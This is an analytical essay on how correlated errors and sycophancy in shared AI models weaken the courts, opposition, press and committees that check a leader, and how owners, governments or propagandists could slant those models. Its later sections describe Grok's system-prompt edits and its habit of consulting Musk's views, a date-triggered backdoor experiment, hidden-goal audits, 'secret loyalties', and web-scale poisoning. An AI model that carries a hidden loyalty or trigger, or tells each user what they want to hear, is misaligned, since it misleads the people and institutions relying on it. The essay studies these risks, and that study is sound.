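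Judges occasionally correct a leader quickly on the facts. On 27 September 2025 Trump said he was sending troops to protect "war ravaged" Portland, Oregon. A week later Karin Immergut, a federal judge he had appointed, blocked the deployment. She relied on sworn statements from police that the protests had become small and mostly peaceful, and wrote that Trump's judgment was "untethered to the facts". Higher courts argued over her order for weeks, and Trump withdrew the troops only at the end of the year, after losing a similar case from Illinois in the Supreme Court. The courts stopped the policy without changing his mind, and he went on saying that Portland was burning. They could do even this much only because the facts were in an American city where the police could testify.

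### A rival's motive

An opposition party has fewer powers than a court and far fewer staff than the government, but it gains directly from exposing a leader's mistakes. Britain has paid its opposition parties public money since 1975 because ministers have the civil service to do their research and the opposition does not.

The available evidence on how these parties use AI is more about writing than research. Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, reports that some Democrats, then in the minority in both chambers of Congress, were pressing their party to use AI-made content in its messaging. One Democratic aide told the *Post* that his office was looking into feeding his boss's past statements to a chatbot so it could imitate the boss's voice. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has stricter rules. Her staff must take training, may not use AI for finished speeches,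 and face unannounced spot checks. Senator Elizabeth Warren does use ChatGPT for research, but to look up demographic information, which is easy to check against official statistics.

Opposition politicians still have a motive to find fault when they use the same AI product as the government, so they ask it different questions. Suppose a minister's aide asks a chatbot why a new port will pay for itself, and an opposition aide asks what would make it lose money. The second answer may mention that the plan needs cargo traffic to double. Na Kyung-won did much the same when she put her own question to the South Korean president's chatbot. Flattery is then less of a problem, because each answer is slanted towards the side that asked, and the public hears both cases. But this doesn't catch a mistake that the model would make for both sides.

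Motive also helps in ways unrelated to AI. An opposition party will spend a week on a detail that a neutral researcher would skip. The party also attracts unhappy officials who want to reveal what they know, which may never have been in a chatbot's training text.

An opposition party that asks a chatbot for ten flaws in a budget will get ten, and some may be invented. A minister who can disprove one will use it to discredit the rest. Parties also look for embarrassing errors rather than important ones, and they stop looking when they agree with the policy, as most of Britain's Conservatives did over Iraq.

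### Can AI make overseers stronger?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could strengthen the institutions that oversee government by making expertise easier to obtain. Governments need specialist agencies to regulate complicated things such as railways and air pollution, but the better an agency understands its subject, the harder it is for judges and legislators to tell whether it is right. During the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about emissions rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

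Courts came to check whether an agency had followed the proper steps rather than whether it was right, and the steps multiplied. A recent revision of the limit on fine soot in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page introduction. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, which left generalist judges with more technical questions to settle themselves.

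Caputo calls government action *scrutable* when outsiders can understand the reasons for it and see who is responsible. He thinks AI could make government action more scrutable without making agencies simpler, because it can translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion and help a judge or legislator get answers from a very large file with little effort. People familiar with the House's adoption of AI made a more defensive argument to the *Post*, that Congress cannot oversee an executive branch that relies heavily on AI unless it keeps pace.

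The drafting lawyers' experience seems to be evidence against this, but they have to check a whole bill, which takes about as long as writing one. Checking a list of suspected errors takes much less time. Suppose an agency's file contains 1,000 factual claims and ten are wrong. A model that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims would flag about 58 passages, including eight of the ten errors, and miss the other two. A committee aide can look up 58 passages in a day or two, and probably nobody on the committee would have read all 1,000 claims. So a model that is far from perfect can still help, provided that it gives the page for each suspected error and somebody checks it.

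The AI tool also has to be able to criticise. The House's Copilot declines to criticise parties or politicians, which keeps official software out of campaigning but could hinder a committee that wants a list of a minister's false statements. A sycophantic model is a problem too, because it gives plausible reasons to an aide who is already sure the agency is wrong. Staff from both parties could limit this by asking the model opposite questions and checking the passages it cites.

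A model also can't find information that nobody put in the file. It can detect that a summary contradicts an appendix or that an estimate ignores published research, but not that an agency never ran a test or that the government withheld dissents, as the White House did before Congress voted on Iraq. Unless the overseers can also demand documents and call witnesses, the model mostly checks the agency's case for internal consistency.

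The agency may have used AI as well. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of it in their 2025 inventory, 445 of which they classed as high-impact. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a formal process again. For example, a new version that turned down many more disability claims would count as a change in policy, even if the regulations stayed the same. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, instead of to expertise in general. Caputo thinks current technology could support this, with testing in each field, but sees AI that verifies the substance of an agency's decision as a more distant possibility.

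The same requirements would make sense for the AI that overseers use. A judge who relies on a model to question an agency should know which version it is and how often it is wrong on that kind of material. Few judges or legislators know this about the chatbots they use now.

Caputo's plan is strongest where the law already makes the government write down its reasons, as it does for pollution limits and many other regulations. Advice to a leader on whether to threaten a neighbouring country usually leaves no such record. The House Democrats who asked Trump for his conversations with Grok would not need AI to understand them if he handed them over.

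## How much do extra checks add when they consult similar models?

A newspaper, a legislative committee, a court, a rival party and an audit office could each correct a leader's false belief, but people in all five may now get some of their information from chatbots. A handful of companies make most of these chatbots. If the models behind them make the same mistakes, five institutions may protect a country little better than one. Mistakes that several sources share are called *correlated errors*, and the more common they are, the less each extra check adds.

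### Five checks and one false belief

Suppose a president wrongly believes that a neighbouring army will not fight, and each of five checks has a 70% chance of noticing the mistake. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five take their view from one model, they notice together or miss together, and the chance is 30%. Now suppose they share one judgment 60% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. The chance that all five miss the mistake is

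0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 18%

When five checks consult similar models, nearly all of the chance that they all miss an error comes from cases where the models give the same judgment. Adding even dozens more such checks would barely reduce that chance.

The value of extra checks also depends on whether they rely on the model at the same moments. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who each decide separately whether to copy an outside source. If the five checks each copy the model 60% of the time but decide separately when to do so, at least one is usually judging independently when the model is wrong. The chance that all five miss the mistake falls to about 6%.

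A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 turns a group of similar sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together. Five sources with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. A hundred such sources count as less than 1.7.

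The effective number is based on the correlation between pairs of checks, which does not determine how often all of them fail at once. Five checks that each separately copy a model 60% of the time have a correlation of 0.36, and all five miss the false belief 6% of the time. Five checks that share a single judgment 36% of the time have the same correlation, but all five miss it 11% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and tests it on 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations was 2.3%. That result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the effective number can make a group look safer than it is.

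### When agreement is weak evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what became known as the jury theorem. If voters decide a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is almost always right. The theorem is a good mathematical argument for a leader to hear many opinions.

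The benefit of extra checks depends on their being independent. If five voters who are each right 70% of the time share one judgment 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than one voter alone. No number of extra voters can raise that above 82%. Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's jury theorem to correlated votes, but his result, like several others that Karge surveys, holds only while the average correlation stays low enough. Under Karge's own strict limit, voters who are right 70% of the time can copy an outside source at most 29% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. If they copy it more often, a large crowd will usually be wrong whenever the source is.

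One newspaper with proof can be enough to check a leader, even if most others disagree. But people who can't judge the evidence themselves go by how many others agree. If the press, the opposition and a committee's analysts all expect an ally to repay its loans, a prime minister will probably treat their agreement as confirmation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how reliable such agreement is among models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer to each of the 1,000 questions. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong 0.01% of the time when they all agreed.

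### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers therefore look at how often models agree when they are wrong, and compare that with chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but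 so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models are more alike. It compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, using a measure that is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracy would produce by chance. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' written answers. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A committee aide who asks one chatbot to check a briefing written by another may therefore get a better verdict than the briefing deserves.

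Some of this agreement arises because certain questions have a wrong answer that tempts almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, and counted only the agreement beyond that. Across 38 models the excess was much smaller, roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This is a fairer measure of how alike two models are, but it doesn't help a leader's critics much, because they are most likely to miss a false claim that misleads every model.

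Leaders seldom ask multiple-choice questions, and evidence on open-ended ones is weaker. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Different models' answers were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline for comparison, answers to unrelated requests, was too low. Answers to the same request typically score about 70% even when they express different ideas. Some extra similarity remained, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish the earlier paper's claim.

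Estimates and forecasts are closer to what a government needs. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models for 529 quantities that people can only estimate. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by 1.7%, while thirty answers with unrelated, unbiased errors would have reduced it by at least 74%. When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread between the answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. A cabinet committee whose members each bring a chatbot's estimate could likewise reach a firm consensus that is no more accurate than the estimates they started with.

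In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 real events, on subjects that included geopolitics and economics. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from a different study, and the models are old, from the period of GPT-4o.

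Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56 even though three different companies make them. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small models, each with two styles of prompt. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested up to 32 models on questions like Kohli's. The table gives the effective number of sources in each case.

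| Study | What the models did | Answers per question | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecast events | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Chose the better of two answers | 3 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models | Estimated quantities | 30 | 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Judged how sentences relate | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Kohli | Judged how sentences relate | 9 | 2.2 |
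| Hossain and colleagues, small models | Chose the better of two answers | 10 | 3.5 |

For comparison, Kohli's figures for human judges on three such tests were between 4.0 and 5.8. People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, but less than models do.

More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes, though not on every test. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the correlation between models' mistakes was 0.20 for small models and 0.56 for the leading three. On a separate set of safety questions, the leading three were again the most alike, but three Gemini models were hardly more alike than the small ones. Some shared mistakes may also come from errors in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong on those questions.

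Better models also make fewer mistakes, which makes the trend less alarming. The averages in Hossain and colleagues' main test imply that two small models are wrong together on about 16% of questions, and two of the leading models on about 5%. If a country's institutions all use the best models, they will share fewer false beliefs than if they all use poor ones.

To correct the leader's errors, though, the critics' model has to be right when the leader's model is wrong. Suppose a prime minister's aide and a committee's aide use two different leading models, and each answers 92 of 100 questions correctly. By the same averages, the committee's model will also be wrong on about five of the eight questions that the prime minister's model gets wrong. It will catch the other three errors, and it will wrongly dispute about three correct answers. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would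 catch about seven of the eight.

A small model that is right only 66% of the time would catch about four errors, because its mistakes overlap little with those of the leading models. But it would also wrongly dispute about 30 correct answers, and an aide who had to check them all would soon stop using it.

### When every institution picks the better model

Institutions can end up missing the same mistakes even if none of them is careless. Suppose a model notices a leader's mistakes 80% of the time. Without the model, each of the five checks independently notices them 70% of the time. If all five switch to the model, each catches more mistakes, but the chance that they all miss a given mistake rises from 0.2% to 20%.

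Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their main example is hiring. A firm that replaces its recruiters' judgment with a more accurate algorithm makes better choices. But if every firm does so, they lose the variety in their recruiters' judgments, and the firms together can end up with worse employees than before, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

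Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If twenty firms ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Good recruiters would also turn down many of the same people, so the 20% is not all due to error.

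Raghavan has since become more sceptical of some of these worries. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the harm that shared advice can do in one kind of hiring market, and finds no grave risk there. But these reassurances apply to markets where one applicant's loss is usually another's gain. When all of a leader's critics miss the same error, no comparable gain offsets the harm.

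A better defence of the common model is that institutions can use it alongside their own judgment. If the five checks keep their 70% chance of noticing a mistake and also consult the model that notices 80%, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.2 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.05%. Even if the checks' own rate fell to 59%, a complete miss would be no more likely than without the model. If it fell to 30%, the chance of a complete miss would be about 3%, more than ten times the chance without the model. Whether a shared model strengthens the checks therefore depends heavily on how well they still notice mistakes on their own.

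The 0.2% figure also understates how often mistakes escaped every check before AI. On foreign policy, the American press tended to stop objecting when the opposition did, so the old checks were far from independent. If they already shared a judgment 60% of the time, a mistake would have escaped them all 18% of the time. A common model that noticed 90% of mistakes would miss only 10%, even if it replaced their judgment entirely.

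The model would be even more useful if it were *well calibrated*, meaning that the claims it gives an 80% chance turn out to be true 80% of the time. A committee could then spend its time on the doubtful claims. Spiro's three models were not well calibrated, and all of them overestimated how often events would happen. Newer models may be better, but if they are not, institutions that share a model will be too confident about the same things.

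### When the model agrees with both sides

Sycophancy causes the opposite problem. In the South Korean dispute over Cabinet meetings, the president and his opponents consulted the same chatbot and got opposite answers. The two sides still disagreed, but the answers gave voters no reason to prefer either one.

Suppose the government is equally likely to be right or wrong, and both it and its critics ask a chatbot whose own judgment is right 70% of the time. In each conversation, there is an 80% chance that the chatbot ignores its judgment and supports whoever is asking. The side its judgment favours always gets support, and the other side gets it 80% of the time. There is therefore an 80% chance that both sides get support, whether or not the government is right. A voter who hears that the chatbot supported both should still think the government has a 50% chance of being right.

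The other 20% of the time, the chatbot gives both sides the same answer, and that answer is right 70% of the time. It is useful because one side did not want to hear it. But a politician who gets an unwelcome answer can ask again or keep quiet about it, so most of the answers that reach the public will be worthless ones that simply agree with whoever asked.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that even independent, competent advisers often appear divided. Among twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certainly right. Even a narrow split among honest advisers is informative, whereas a count of sycophantic answers mostly reflects how many people on each side asked. If fourteen honest advisers are each right 70% of the time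 and divide eight to six, the majority still has an 84% chance of being right.

Shared error is more likely when a question has a factual answer and nobody asking has a stake in it, such as how many working tanks a distant country has. With no user preference to match, the model gives everyone much the same answer, including the same mistake. Sycophancy is more likely when people disagree about what is proper or wise, when the wording reveals the answer the user wants, or when the product has a profile of the user. Researchers have had few politicians' conversations to study, so these are inferences from test questions.

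When similar models give the government, the opposition and the press the same wrong answer, the question looks settled to outsiders, and nothing prompts them to look further. When the models instead give each side a plausible case for what it already believes, the question looks evenly balanced, and outsiders may give up on finding the truth.

Both can happen at once if the government and the opposition start from the same false premise, as the Bush administration and many Democrats did about the threat from Iraq. Had both parties asked a sycophantic chatbot how soon Saddam Hussein could have a nuclear weapon, it might have accepted the premise from each of them. A chatbot's sycophancy keeps a dispute going only where the parties already disagree, and they often agree about foreign threats.

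### What one dissenter can add

A single source that doesn't depend on the model can therefore add a lot. Suppose five checks rely on one model and together miss a leader's mistake 30% of the time. Five more checks that consult the same model leave the figure at 30%. Adding a reporter who knows an officer in the neighbouring army cuts it to 15%, even if she notices the mistake only half the time. She is less reliable than any of the other checks, but she helps more because her failures are unrelated to theirs.

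A dissenter also has to persuade people, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how hard that is when all she has is a different opinion. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option, so the right answer was often in the minority. A judge who polled all 15 would almost always have seen the right answer but could not have told from the poll which one it was.

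Independent critics also raise more false alarms. If each of five independent checks wrongly objects to a sound belief one time in ten, a leader will hear at least one mistaken objection 41% of the time. If the five shared a model and erred together, the figure would be 10%. Frequent false alarms make the next objection easy to dismiss, unless it comes with a document, a photograph or a witness whom somebody else can question. First-hand evidence shows the reporter what the model missed and gives other people a way to check her.

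A lone dissenter may also make it easier for others to doubt the majority. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments with panels of AI advisers in which one dissenter made people less likely to follow the majority, but wider disagreement confused them.

People can also consult a model without adopting its mistakes. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what three models would have predicted, but this was because both were moving towards the truth. Spiro found no reliable sign of further influence, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The site's combined forecasts were also far more accurate than those of any of the models. Metaculus users have had a lot of practice and find out when they are wrong, whereas a legislator who repeats a chatbot's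 view of a foreign army may wait years to find out.

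## Who could mislead a government and its critics at once?

The mistakes that models share by accident fall on subjects their training text covered badly, but someone who slants a model on purpose can choose the subject. If the government, the opposition and the press all use that model, one change could mislead all of them about that subject, such as whether a neighbouring army will fight. A more capable model would not remove the error, because the model would be working as that person intended.

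Owners and employees of AI companies could mislead a government and its critics at once directly. Governments could do it by pressuring the companies, and propagandists could do it by filling the web with text for models to read.

### Owners and staff

A chatbot usually receives a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from its developer, before the user's question. An employee with the right access can change the prompt in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once.

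On 14 May 2025, somebody at Musk's company xAI changed Grok's system prompt to make the chatbot give a particular answer about South African politics. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025) reports that people who asked Grok about baseball or video games on Musk's social network X got replies about "white genocide", an alleged campaign against South Africa's white farmers. Musk often makes this allegation, and the South African government strongly denies Trump's version of it.

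Users noticed the same day. SpaceDaily reported that when one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to bring the subject up. By Thursday the replies seemed to have stopped. Late that day, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its review process, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who had tested Grok with a photo from a dog show, concluded that someone had written the answer in and mistakenly made it appear far too often. Without the mistake, only people who asked about South Africa would have seen the answer, and fewer would have wondered where it came from.

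xAI had given much the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. On that occasion users found that the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The February instruction is the more worrying of the two for a democracy, because it would have hidden criticism of a president from any reporter or legislator who asked Grok about him.

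Grok also favoured its owner without anyone telling it to. xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Within two days, users on X had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. When he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the steps it displayed included a search of Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran ordinary searches and set out both sides' arguments.

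Willison found nothing in the system prompt about consulting Musk. He guessed that Grok had inferred that it should do so from Musk's ownership of xAI, and on 15 July xAI gave a similar explanation. The company added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Five months later Trump spent hours consulting Grok with Musk present, though nothing suggests that Musk's views affected the answers.

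Grok 4 displayed its searches, which is how outsiders found in July that it was looking up Musk's opinions. If it had absorbed those opinions during training, it could have repeated them without searching, and users would have seen only the answer.

### A slant that waits

A more careful insider could avoid the mistakes that exposed Grok. Most outside testing happens before a model's release, so an employee could change the system prompt weeks later, shortly before an election. The employee could also train the model to behave normally until a cue appears. System prompts often contain the date, so "October 2028" could serve as the cue, and the employee could use users' locations to limit the slant to a few closely contested districts.

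Researchers have already built models with cues of this kind. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a 2024 experiment with models that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behavior out of them failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors who could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) succeeded, and the team that could only ask it questions failed. A newspaper or parliamentary committee that tests a commercial chatbot can also only ask it questions, like the team that failed.

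Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn of what they call secret loyalties. A company's chief executive, or a head of state, might have a model trained to serve him while it appears to serve everyone else. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, the loyalty might pass to later models. They are writing about seizing power, for which the AI would need to do the work of loyal soldiers and officials. Slanting advice would require much less of the AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that testers who see only a model's answers can already miss such loyalties.

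No insider is publicly known to have slanted a chatbot to win an election, and Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment suggests that such a slant could have only a small effect on voters. A slant in the material that aides and reporters use for research may matter more, because they pass it on to people who never used the chatbot.

### Governments that press AI companies

A government does not need an insider if the company has reasons to please it. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to write those conditions into every new contract for these models. The conditions, as quoted by Government Executive (2025),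 require models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, admit uncertainty, and not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas". A Department of Energy notice of the same title (2026) put the memo into effect there.

Most people would want a government's AI to meet these conditions. But somebody has to decide which answers are dogma, and here the administration does. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, had said that the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. However, Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the memo reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only to name the order. The memo also exempts national security systems. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the memo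 as weak because companies may evaluate their own models and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would apply to the chatbots everyone else uses. Under it, a company that distorts its system's answers for undisclosed "ideological objectives" could be illegally deceiving consumers. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might also break the law, according to Rozen and Godoy (2026) in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) reply for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

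Individual officials and courts have also objected to what chatbots say about politicians. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The same month, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. That autumn Google withdrew its Gemma model from a public testing site after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained about a sexual misconduct allegation it had invented against her.

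Much official pressure has nothing to do with politics. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users, after people alleged that it had encouraged users who were thinking of suicide. Most voters would want officials to ask about that, but such inquiries also get a company's lawyers used to changing a model's answers when officials object.

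### When the leader captures the critics' tools

In Harari's argument, the AI captures the leader, but a leader could also capture the AI tools his critics use by pressuring the companies that make them. He would still know what he believed and why, while reporters, senators' aides and opposition researchers would rely on a slanted source without noticing.

FAI's commentary explains how this could happen in the United States without anyone giving an order. Officials in every branch use the same few models. The executive branch buys from the companies that make these models, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of those companies. It also grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.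 The agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties are also in the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a slant towards China or a company's owner, but little reason to look for one towards the president.

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a model that users like equally. When users ask about the president's tariffs, the first version's answer is that most economists expect them to raise prices, and the second's is that economists disagree. The company is waiting for the government to grant it an export licence, and it releases the second version. A treasury analyst, a reporter and an opposition aide who ask about the tariffs will all read that economists disagree. Some economists do disagree, so nobody has an error to report. But the critics have lost one of their better arguments, and the president did not have to persuade anyone.

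Presidents have pressured information companies before. During the pandemic, officials in Joe Biden's White House pushed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation, and some publicly raised the prospect of new regulation. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had no standing, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

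FAI's commentary shows that the executive has the means and a motive, but it gives no example of a company that has slanted a model's facts to please a president. American companies can also refuse, which Chinese companies in practice cannot. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist. Other companies will have noticed both the refusal and the blacklisting.

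The press and campaign groups easily found the formal measures because the government published them. If a company quietly adjusts its model before the government orders it to, there is no order for a reporter to obtain.

### Propaganda written for machines

An outsider who cannot edit a chatbot's instructions can still write some of the text it draws on. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The French agency that monitors foreign interference exposed part of the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are clumsy to use and have few human readers, so the researchers suspected that they were really meant for the software that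 gathers text for AI.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted that this showed successful manipulation, objecting that NewsGuard had chosen the claims and had included prompts designed to draw out falsehoods. When they put their own questions to four chatbots, about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often to say that a claim was disputed. Most of the references were in answers about obscure subjects, on which a search found little reliable reporting. They conclude that a shortage of good sources, rather than skilful planting, explains the results. The more recent test by NPR and NewsGuard was also fairly reassuring about chatbots.

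The network's articles therefore have little effect when thousands of journalists cover the same subject. But leaders and their critics often ask about subjects that few journalists cover, such as a mutiny in a distant garrison. A government aide and an opposition researcher who both searched for news of the mutiny could read the same planted article, even if the network had failed to influence a million people asking about the war in Ukraine.

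State media can also influence AI models without being aimed at them. Eddie Yang, Hannah Waight and others later found text from China's state-controlled media in a large public collection of training data. When they gave an open-weight model extra training on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial chatbots also described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The comparison between languages is weak evidence on its own, because people who write in Chinese may hold different opinions, but the extra training shows that state media text can change a model's answers. This matters to any democracy that shares a language with a large censored state. In Taiwan, for example, the president and the opposition are both likely to ask their questions in Chinese.

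*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, from a Stanford professor's newsletter, Free Systems, describes a slant that probably nobody planned. In the last week of Japan's snap election in early 2026, he and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 fictional voters and asked several models which party each should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, although it holds only about 0.9% of lower house seats and several other parties took similar positions on the issues tested. Changing a voter's stance on one issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by at most 7.

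The Japanese Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, that anyone can read for free. Japan's large newspapers have told AI companies to respect their blocks on the programs that collect web pages, and two of them have sued the AI search company Perplexity. When Free Systems asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, the models classified the big newspapers and broadcasters correctly every time but often called the party's site independent journalism. The party's site was also among the sources the models cited most.

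The test does not prove that the citations caused the recommendations. A cabinet minister will not ask a chatbot how to vote, but a minister's aide and an opposition aide may both ask one what the press says about a defence bill, and both could receive a party's arguments labelled as news. Free Systems expects parties to begin writing for AI deliberately, as some Chinese local officials already do. Newspapers have good reason to block AI, but as more of them do, partisan text makes up a larger share of what the models can read.

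### Relying on another country's model

Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments and opposition parties depend on a few foreign ones. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Some weeks later the administration lifted the restrictions, which ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties to cybersecurity concerns.

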